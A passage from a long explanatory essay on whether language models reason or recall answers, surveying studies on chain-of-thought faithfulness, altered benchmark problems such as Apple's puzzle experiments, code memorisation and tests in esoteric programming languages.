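For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero, even though the sample contained the answers to many of the steps. Documents that explain a method mattered more for these questions. When the models had to find the slope of a line between two points, a formula or program for calculating slopes appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

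Ruis and colleagues examined only a small sample of the training data, and they acknowledge that the decisive documents may have been too rare to appear in it. Their method, influence functions, also calls for caution. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without all the text that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions pointed to that text. The highlighted examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. A page about slopes might therefore rank highly partly for some other reason, such as its step-by-step layout.

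Taken at face value, these results show that the models had learned a method and could apply it to other numbers, which is more than retrieving answers. But finding a slope with new numbers is only a light adaptation of a familiar problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models can solve problems that need a new combination of methods.

### Is the written reasoning real?

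*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, challenges the view that a chain of thought is direct evidence of reasoning. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples included the working of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models wrote. In a second training set, the researchers swapped the working between mazes, so each maze still had its correct path, but the working before it came from a different maze.

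The table shows how models trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes of one type performed on new mazes of that type and on open, cave-like ones.

| Training examples | Correct paths, same type | Valid working among correct paths, same type | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | none written | 0.1% |
| Path with correct working | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Path with swapped working | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

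Models did much better on mazes when they wrote something before the answer, but it made little difference whether that text had anything to do with the maze. Rewarding right answers also doesn't necessarily improve the steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on mazes with loops and then added reinforcement learning, the share of correct paths on that type of maze rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of those correct paths with valid working fell from 81% to 43%.

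The results for cave-like mazes are relevant to part (a). Models that solved about four fifths of familiar mazes solved few or none of this unfamiliar type, which suggests that they had not learned a general search method. But these were tiny models with a single skill, and it is unclear how far the results apply to models trained on most of the internet.

Results for larger models are more mixed. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much each step in a chain of thought affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model for its answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the two changes. For example, if confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact and from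 0.40 to 0.20 with them altered, the step scores (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11.

On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by the open model Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning they had almost no effect. For the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B, the share was nearly 30%. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but it fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones, so some of the steps do affect the answer.

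A low score also doesn't prove that a step wasn't part of the model's reasoning. When a model confirms a correct result, the check doesn't change the answer, just as an accountant who re-adds a column doesn't change a correct total. The method can also miss steps that only become useful later, because it has the model answer immediately after each step.

### Reasoning behind an unfaithful trace

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Such a text is a poor guide to the model's process, but its unfaithfulness doesn't show what that process was. People's explanations of their own decisions can also be unreliable, as Kambhampati and colleagues note, but that doesn't mean people never reason.

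The extreme case is a trace with no content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, ignoring carries. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, for example, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On long lists, the model failed when it had to answer at once but succeeded when it could first write a row of dots. The dots gave it more places to calculate, even though they recorded nothing. Teaching the model to use them was hard, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

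Dots help with work that a model can do in parallel, such as checking many pairs at once. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, they cannot help when each step needs the result of the one before, such as in following an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. A written chain of reasoning can help there because it carries results forward. Its text must then contain information the model can use, though people may not be able to read it.

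Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models on small systems of equations. With meaningless filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the models were computing. When they asked DeepSeek V3 to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared in its internal activity over the early dots, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Across four kinds of task, a decoding method that used only the models' internal activity recovered the intermediate values 82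 to 94% of the time.

To test whether this activity affected the answer, the researchers copied it from one question to another. For example, one question asked for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and the other asked for the same sum with a different person's age. After the copy, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. Even when that answer didn't come first, it rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates. The hidden values therefore influence the answer, although the model clearly doesn't rely on the dots alone to reach it.

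Earlier studies of two-step questions, which Brauer and colleagues summarise, found similar signs without any filler. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model first has to identify Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues found that models represented the singer internally, though the evidence for the second step was weaker. Biran and colleagues traced the first step to early layers of the network and the second to later ones. In some cases the singer's identity seems to emerge too late for the remaining layers to use it. When the researchers fed activity from later layers back into earlier ones, the models corrected up to 66% of their wrong answers. Models can therefore infer an answer through an intermediate step without writing that step down. This refutes the claim that models only look up answers, but it doesn't show that they can reason about unfamiliar problems, because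 the facts in these studies are familiar and the inferences short.

A model can also use memory and reasoning at the same time. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained open models to memorise wrong answers to particular questions, and separately added misleading hints to the models' chains of thought. Each intervention changed some answers, and the two together changed more. Both had less effect in mathematics and logic, on larger models, and on models trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating another model's output. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger reasoning. The resistance to false memories supports that view, but the resistance to hints is harder to interpret, because a model that ignored its own chain of thought would also resist hints.

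### What would count against each view

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that what models do lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. In the position paper, he and his colleagues speculate that it acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if a person can't make sense of it. They propose investigating this idea, and they don't deny that the models solve hard problems.

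The best evidence against Kambhampati's view would be chains of thought that remain valid as problems become longer and less familiar, in large models whose accuracy collapses when irrelevant steps replace the original ones. Deleting high-scoring steps harms performance, which is already weak evidence of this kind. Kambhampati also describes an "inference horizon", a limit to how far a model can follow steps, which newer models have extended. Unless he says in advance where the horizon lies for a given model, approximate retrieval can explain any success after the fact.

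Mitchell's view is easier to test. She says that the text of a chain of thought need not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it is unnecessary. Her research suggests models sometimes solve visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts. If models generally succeed this way, their accuracy should drop when researchers remove the shortcuts. She would have less reason for concern if models stayed accurate and could also state the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

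Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". His laboratory has published results similar to those of Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" experiments, in which models failed on longer versions of simple puzzles. A model would meet his standard, however it worked internally, if it applied a given procedure without error to problems far longer than those in its training, without using a separate program to do the work.

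Bubeck makes the strongest claim, and part of it is easy to check. He attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He would be wrong if these newer models broke down on the same puzzles. His comparison of OpenAI's model to a human reasoner is harder to test. He says that OpenAI has released the chain of thought behind its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but according to Quanta Magazine, the company published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outsiders therefore can't alter the original steps to see which mattered.

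The best available comparison of models with people is evidence against Bubeck's claim that they reason alike, but it isn't decisive. Kargupta and colleagues compared about 170,000 chains of thought from 17 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The people monitored their own progress more and used more abstract concepts, while the models tended to move step by step from the given facts towards an answer. The difference was greatest on loosely defined problems. But the study compares what models and people said, which may not match what either was doing, and it predates the models Bubeck has in mind. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that models fail to reason, because they could, like Block's Martians, reason differently from people.

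## Tests that change familiar problems

Because a chain of thought is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, many researchers look only at the answers. They alter a problem that the model can solve, much as a teacher changes the numbers in last year's exam, so that the same reasoning still works but a remembered answer doesn't. If accuracy falls on the altered version, they infer that the model relied on recall.

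Researchers at Microsoft have automated this in a system called RE-IMAGINE, as Lawrence explains in *A Ladder of Reasoning*. It uses a language model to translate a test question into a short Python program, changes the program and translates it back into words. Running the changed program gives the correct answer to the new question. Some changes replace a number or add a useless fact. Others keep the original question and add a hypothetical in which one of its facts is different. On GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, models scored high on the original questions and clearly lower on both kinds of changed question.

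### When a fall in accuracy is evidence of recall

A lower score on an altered problem is evidence of memorised answers only if the altered problem is no harder for someone who works it out. Suppose a student knows the right method for addition but makes a slip in 5% of three-digit sums. We should expect slips in about 10% of six-digit sums because they have twice as many digits to add, so the lower score would not be evidence of memorised answers.

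Microsoft's researchers designed their altered problems to be no harder than the originals. They plausibly succeeded when only a number changes, but this is less clear when a fact changes, because the solver has to work out which steps the change affects. Lawrence reports that models did far worse on two-step problems with a changed fact than on six-step originals, so the number of steps can't explain the gap. Revising a stated fact may still add difficulty that the number of steps doesn't measure.

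A better check is to see how people do on both versions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was slightly easier, but the models did worse on it. One explanation is that their training data contained more of the 2024 questions. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only 30 questions a year and different students sat each exam.

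The altered problem must also have an answer, and the model must understand what changed. If these conditions hold, the score on the altered problems is as informative as the drop. When a model falls from 90% to 70%, recall may account for 20 points of its original score, but the model still solved 70% of the problems when the remembered answers were no longer correct.

### Early results

Two studies made the method well known, both using models that developers have long since replaced. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks under unfamiliar assumptions. One task was to add 27 and 62 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so the answer is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and much less reliable in base 9. The researchers checked that the models understood the notation by asking them which number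 comes after a given one.

The models still did better than chance across the tasks, so they were not just reciting. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, because the method is the same as in base 10 but they have had less practice carrying at nine. The drop in GPT-4's performance therefore shows that it depended on practice, which is a weaker conclusion than that it depended on remembered answers.

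Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* in 2024. They turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered it much more, by 17.5 to 65.7 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

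The small falls are better evidence about recall than the large ones, because if the best models had memorised the answers to GSM8K, their scores should have dropped sharply when the numbers changed. The kiwi problem shows a different habit. School problems rarely include an unnecessary number, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number in a problem.

Sometimes the altered question is much easier than the original, so added difficulty can't explain a wrong answer. In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he is my son". The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2024, users found that GPT-4o and similar models often still gave this solution when the surgeon was explicitly described as the boy's father. A literal reading is enough to answer correctly, so the familiar wording must have triggered the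 familiar answer. It helps to know that a model has memorised the original, and the completion test in *The Riddle Riddle* can establish this.

### Unstable answers to an easy question

The best-controlled test of this kind uses a very simple puzzle. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the two numbers and kept both at seven or below, so nobody who understands the question would find one version harder than another.

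GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, over 60 attempts at each. Asking it to think carefully didn't remove the difference. To find out whether the model was failing at some basic step, Nezhurina and colleagues asked control questions about how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and requires the same addition. Models handled all the controls without such large differences between versions, so they could read the numbers, follow the family relations and add one.

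The models couldn't reliably put these steps together for every pair of numbers. Partial rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic could produce this unevenness. That is only a guess, since Nezhurina and colleagues measured the models' answers and didn't examine their circuits.

Reasoning models did better on average, but the scores of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely on some versions of the problem, including those with more relatives or with friends in place of siblings. There was also evidence of contamination: Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions that had been public before its release than on later ones, and a small Llama model went from scoring zero to performing well after training on Alice problems. Although the journal version appeared in January 2026, most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Because the problem is now well known,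 a good score from a newer model on the original wording would mean little, and a proper retest needs new wording as well as new numbers.

### Unfamiliar rules

The Alice problem shows models failing on familiar material, but tests with new rules are more useful for part (a). *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, gives a model a randomly generated grammar and a string, and asks whether the grammar can produce the string. A grammar here is a list of replacement rules. For example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F, while C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not the same string with its first two symbols swapped.

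The test used 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols. So many grammars are possible that a model has almost certainly never seen the one it is given, though computer science courses teach how to solve the general problem. Random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%, while three small open models did no better than chance.

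These averages hide a large difference between small and large problems. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, so new rules alone did not make them fail, but accuracy fell towards chance as the grammars and strings grew. A textbook method checks every way to cut each stretch of the string in two. That makes 165 cuts for a string of 10 symbols and 20,825 for a string of 50. Each cut may require checking hundreds of rules, so a person working with pencil and paper would also give up on the longer strings.

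Petty and colleagues expected the chain of thought to grow roughly as the cube of the string's length. Instead, it peaked early, at about a tenth of the permitted length, and then shrank. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose working is visible, this coincided with a change of method. They tried to derive short strings from the rules, but for longer ones they argued from superficial features, such as whether a certain symbol appeared. GPT-5 classified the methods, and people checked a sample. OpenAI hides the working of o3 and o4-mini, so their change of method is inferred from the length of their output.

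The paper appeared in July 2026, but the OpenAI results come from April and May 2025. Scores on RELIC broadly rose with scores on general reasoning tests, which suggests that newer models would do better, but that trend doesn't show whether they would avoid the collapse or only reach it later.

The mathematics test OMEGA, which Sun and colleagues based on Boden's categories, shows a similar decline. Its forty problem generators produce new questions in six fields at increasing levels of difficulty. For example, the task of finding the highest common factor gets harder as the numbers get larger. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini scored near the maximum on the easiest level and near zero on the hardest. The problems were new to the models at every level, so again newness alone can't explain the decline.

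Slips don't fully explain it either. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems that asked for the rank of a matrix, which has a standard step-by-step method. Between the first difficulty level and the seventh, the share of the text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, and the model guessed at the answer instead. The calculations it still did were more accurate on the harder problems, so it failed largely because it calculated too little. At the hardest level of a letter-sorting problem, the models failed every time even when given more attempts, although a methodical solution needed to keep track of only 36 intermediate results.

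### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple's study became the most disputed test of this kind. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of pieces on a line, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

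The researchers gave models the rules, asked for a full list of moves and checked every move with a simulator. The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used less text. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, but all the models scored zero on large ones.

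Two further findings suggested that the length of the answers didn't fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chain of thought became shorter, with most of the allowance unused. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help either. The critic Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the results showed that even the newest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably".

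The first replies criticized the study's design. Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to Claude Opus. The clearest is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's program marked every answer wrong. A model that correctly replied "impossible" would have scored zero. This disqualifies the largest River Crossing puzzles as evidence, but not the smaller ones or the other three puzzles.

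Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. His first draft assumed that they had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. On that assumption, the 64,000-token limit allows only six or seven discs, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Writing the 12-disc solution once, at about ten tokens a move, takes about 41,000 tokens, well within the limit. Most models collapsed before nine discs, where the solution takes about 5,000. Lawsen accepted the correction and argued instead that models choose to stop early. He cites a model that wrote that the pattern continued but it would stop there to keep the answer short. That may explain some failures, but not the ones in which a model made an illegal move.

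Lawsen's third objection was that the models knew the solution and only failed to write it out. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. But this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, which weakens his test because a model could pass by recalling it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that the algorithm appears often in training data, which he says explains why giving it to the models made no difference. The puzzle's familiarity also weakens Marcus's reading, because a puzzle in so many textbooks is hardly outside the training distribution, and only the long lists of moves are unfamiliar.

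*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by another team, repeated the two most disputed puzzles. Once the team removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs, so Apple's result on that puzzle was largely due to a mistake in the test. Apple's Tower of Hanoi result held up, because models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

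Newer models may not have this fault. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that models from GPT-5.5 onwards lack it, but he gave no figures, and no one appears to have published a rerun on those models. His claim is plausible given how much the models have improved, but for now it rests on his word, and he works for OpenAI, which makes them.

### What a collapse can tell us

Even if the Hanoi result is sound for the models of 2025, it doesn't prove that they had merely learned the solutions for small stacks and had no general method. Some arithmetic shows why.

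To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, then puts the other *n* − 1 back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect run is *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The table gives this chance for three values of *p*.

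| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A model that uses the correct method but makes a mistake once in a hundred moves would usually solve the puzzle with five discs but almost never with nine. Even if it got 99.99% of moves right, it would have only a 4% chance of solving the puzzle with 15 discs, and a better than one in three chance of scoring zero in 25 attempts. Because the number of moves doubles with each disc, we should expect a constant rate of small errors to cause a sudden collapse in the model's score.

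The calculation slightly underestimates a model's chance of success, because a model can sometimes correct itself. Shojaee and colleagues did not require the shortest solution, so a legal but pointless move did no harm if the model later undid it. The formula also can't explain why models could carry out more than a hundred Hanoi moves and still fail at planning puzzles with shorter solutions. If slips were the only cause of failure, a model should fail after roughly the same number of moves in every puzzle. The number of moves is a poor measure of how much thought a puzzle needs. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is almost automatic, whereas Blocks World offers many possible moves at every turn and asks for the shortest solution, which is very hard to find in general.

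Slips also don't explain why the chains of thought became shorter. The same thing happened in RELIC and OMEGA, where models shifted from calculating to guessing as the problems grew. Perhaps training rewarded brief answers, or the models had rarely seen anyone write out a thousand moves. Either would be a serious weakness in practice, since a user wants the whole answer, but neither would mean that the models lacked the method.

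A better experiment would record where the first error occurs. If the model can apply the method but makes random mistakes, its error rate should be about the same at move 20 and move 200. If it has only learned how short solutions go, errors should become much more common beyond the solution lengths in its training data. Researchers need to know what is in that data to identify those lengths.

### Small models with known training data

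Some researchers therefore train small models themselves. A team led by Chengshuai Zhao at Arizona State University did this in 2025 with letter puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. One rule shifted every letter along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turned A into N. Another rearranged the letters, turning APPLE into EAPPL. The model learned to write out its steps and did well on words like those in its training. It failed when the researchers trained it on one rule and tested it on another. After training on four-letter words, it also failed on words of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to match the length it was trained on. Even meaningless symbols in front of the word caused it to make mistakes.

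The team called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage". Their results show that a model can write convincing steps without having a general rule, but the tests were very demanding. A model that has seen only one rule can't know what another one does. And if every training word has four letters, "shift each letter" and "write four letters" fit the examples equally well. A child who had seen only four-letter examples would choose "shift each letter" because of what they already know about words, but a model trained from scratch has no such knowledge.

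In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test. The task was to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some connections blocked. The researchers first trained the models on random walks over all the maps, which taught them which points were neighbours, and then on shortest routes from only one map. They could then test two kinds of novelty separately, by asking for routes on the other maps or for routes longer than any in the training.

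On unseen maps, the models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when that route was no longer than those they had practised. They had never seen a shortest route on those maps, so they must have learned something general about finding one. The small maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues had no comparable exposure to cave-like mazes before being tested on them, which may partly explain why they failed.

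The models had practised routes of up to 20 steps and did worse on longer ones, succeeding on 77% of routes with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those with 31 to 40. To test whether this was only an accumulation of ordinary errors, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, both within the practised length, and tested them separately. The models solved both halves of 80% of the routes with 31 to 40 steps, but they found the whole route in only 59% of those cases.

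Tong and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably join steps they had mastered. Unlike the Hanoi results, their evidence goes beyond counting slips. But cutting the route in two gives the model the point to pass through, and finding that point is part of the problem. Someone who can get from home to the station and from the station to the museum may not realise that the station is on the way to the museum. Some of the 41% of failures may therefore be failures to plan the route rather than to join its parts. Whatever the cause, extra attempts at test time did not prevent the failures, and the models improved only when their training included some slightly longer routes.

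Sun and colleagues took an existing 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, and controlled only the last stage of its training, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Training on easy logic puzzles raised accuracy by 61 points on equally easy puzzles and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 points on equally easy problems and 8 points on harder ones.

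The model did much worse when it had to combine skills. After practising highest common factors of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, it was no better at problems that needed both, such as finding the highest common factor of two polynomials. Its scores on problems that needed a new approach mostly stayed near zero. It could already solve about 70% of some unusual matrix problems, but its score fell by 30 points after it trained on ordinary ones, apparently because it then applied the ordinary method everywhere. The test problems are often harder than the practice ones for people too, so the low scores reflect difficulty as well as novelty. Difficulty doesn't explain the 30-point drop, because the same model was tested on the same problems before and after training.

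### From small models to large ones

We can learn more from a small model's success than from its failure. When an eight-layer network learns to find routes on maps it has never practised on, it shows that this kind of network, trained in this way, can learn a method that works beyond its examples. A larger one presumably can too. If a small model fails, we learn only that its particular training was not enough. A large model has been trained on text about many subjects, of many lengths and formats, and may have learned from some of it what the small model's examples left out.

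The models also differ in how they work. The route-finding models had to answer directly, without a chain of thought in which to try a route and revise it. The Arizona model did write out steps, but it had no general knowledge of letters or words. The Arizona team also gave an example from a commercial model, a version of Google's Gemini. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, it reasoned correctly that 1776 was one and then concluded that it was a normal year. When The Decoder tried the question in 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to asking whether chain-of-thought text is "really" reasoning, which he considers the least interesting question about it.

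The small models' results deserve attention because large models showed a similar pattern. In 2025, o3 could apply a grammar it had never seen when the grammar was small, but not when it was large. The small route-finding models handled new maps but failed on longer routes. In both cases, length hurt performance more than unfamiliarity did. That counts against the simplest form of part (a), in which models fail as soon as the material is unfamiliar. It supports a narrower version, in which they fail when an unfamiliar problem also takes many dependent steps. The two groups may still fail for different reasons, since the route-finding models didn't write out any working, while the large models wrote less on the problems that needed more. Developers could correct the large models' fault by rewarding thorough work on long problems, without giving the models any new method.

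## Recalled code and programs in unfamiliar languages

Altered puzzles show how models perform when a remembered answer no longer fits. A more basic question about code is how much of it models have memorised. Public code is so repetitive that a model could write a lot of it from memory alone. Researchers have looked for memorised code in models' output and have tested models in programming languages with very little code to remember.

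### Two kinds of memorised code

A model has memorised code verbatim if it reproduces a passage of its training data word for word, or nearly so. Even the strongest models do this. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, after finding that leading models reproduced the official fixes almost exactly.

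Comparing texts misses code that a model has memorised but writes differently. Suppose a file in the training data contains a function (a named, reusable piece of a program) that charges €4.90 for delivery to Lyon, €6.20 to Nice and €5.50 everywhere else. That function checks the cities one after another, while the model's version looks the city up in a table of prices. Almost no lines match, but the model could not have worked out those three prices itself. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorisation, meaning the same behaviour in different text.

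A model can write a function that behaves identically to one in its training data without having memorised it, just as two programmers can independently write functions that sort a list correctly. Meeus and colleagues therefore compared a model before and after it trained on certain files. They counted a function as memorised only if the model reproduced its behaviour after this training but not before.

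The researchers gave each version of the model the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and some of the preceding code, but no description of what the function should do. A coding agent then devised ten test situations, ran the original function and the model's function in each, and compared everything the two did, including any files they changed. At least 80% of the results had to match. The functions came from six collections in five programming languages, and the researchers kept only those with distinctive logic, such as business rules.

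The largest model tested, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the collection. In the clearest case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model arranged the code quite differently but matched the original in 80% of the tests, while the earlier version matched it in none. Verbatim memorisation was rarer, at 0.3% to 1.0% across all the models. Comparing the texts would have missed 92% of the functions found by the behaviour test.

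These percentages measure how often a model, given the opening of a function from its training data, completed it as the original programmer had. The models rarely did, even with that hint, so they can't have stored most of the distinctive code they trained on. The percentages don't measure how much of a model's everyday output is memorised.

Actual recall could still be higher. The 32-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 7-billion-parameter one, and the leading closed models are probably larger than either. The method also excludes functions the earlier version could already reproduce, which made up as much as 6.3% of those in C, and some of these may have been memorised in earlier training. But the later version had also become better at programming in general, so it may have worked out some of the functions counted as memorised.

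Repetition also makes it harder to tell recall from learning. The Python functions that the model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A programmer who had read 83 versions of a routine would also know it by heart and write it in their own way, and most people would call that learning.

### Rewording the task

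Researchers can also look for memorised code without access to the training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models from 2023 and 2024 on 19 benchmarks. They reworded the tasks or gave the variables meaningless names, making the changes stronger at each step but never so strong that a person would answer differently. Their measure, sensitivity, is the largest drop in answer quality from one step to the next. If quality goes from 0.9 to 0.8, then to 0.3 and 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.5. A model relying on memory should fail suddenly as the wording changes, while one that has learned the general pattern should get worse gradually.

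Sensitivity was below 0.3 when models summarised code, mostly below 0.4 when they wrote it, and between 0.4 and 0.7 when they wrote tests for existing code. The most suspicious result was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Djiré and colleagues suspect memorisation, and they list APPS in StarCoder's training data. But they also list CodeContest, another of their benchmarks, and StarCoder was much less sensitive on that one, so training on a benchmark is evidently not enough to make a model highly sensitive on it.

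A low score is hard to interpret too. All eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes that researchers had long suspected of being in the training data. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign of real generalisation, but they also suggest that a model may have seen some examples so often that it tolerates small changes to them. A high score shows where a model is fragile, but the reason may be only that the model never knew the subject well.

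If models wrote code mostly from memory, they should do badly in languages with little code to remember. This is the reasoning behind tests in esoteric programming languages, which were invented as jokes or intellectual challenges and which hardly anyone uses.

### The same program in Python and Brainfuck

In Python, a program that prints the letter A takes one short line:

```python
print("A")
```

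In Brainfuck, it looks like this:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells that all start at zero, and a pointer marks the current cell. `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, and `+` and `-` add or subtract one. A full stop prints the character whose code number is in the current cell, and a comma reads one character from the user. Square brackets form a loop that repeats the code inside them until the current cell is zero.

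The program above starts by raising the first cell to 8. Each time round the loop, it moves right, adds 8 to the second cell, moves back and subtracts 1 from the first. After eight rounds, the first cell is empty and the second contains 64. The program then moves to the second cell, adds 1 and prints character number 65, which is A.

Arithmetic is much more awkward. If a user types "5 7" and wants the sum, the program receives three characters, with the codes 53, 32 and 55. It has to skip the space, subtract 48 from each of the other codes to get the digits, and add them. It must then split the result, 12, into 1 and 2, and turn each digit back into a character. A cell can't hold a number above 255, so the program has to spread larger numbers over several cells. It also has to record the sign of negative numbers separately. These steps are simple, but a single misplaced `>` makes the commands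 after it act on the wrong cells.

### EsoLang-Bench

Sharma and Chopra built EsoLang-Bench, first published in March 2026, around 80 ordinary programming problems. The easiest ask for things like the sum of two numbers, and the hardest for standard algorithms such as finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Models had to solve each problem in five esoteric languages. Besides Brainfuck, these were:

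- Befunge-98, in which the program is a two-dimensional grid and execution can travel in any of four directions
- Whitespace, which consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks
- Unlambda, which has no variables, only functions applied to other functions
- Shakespeare, in which the characters of a play hold numbers and change them through dialogue

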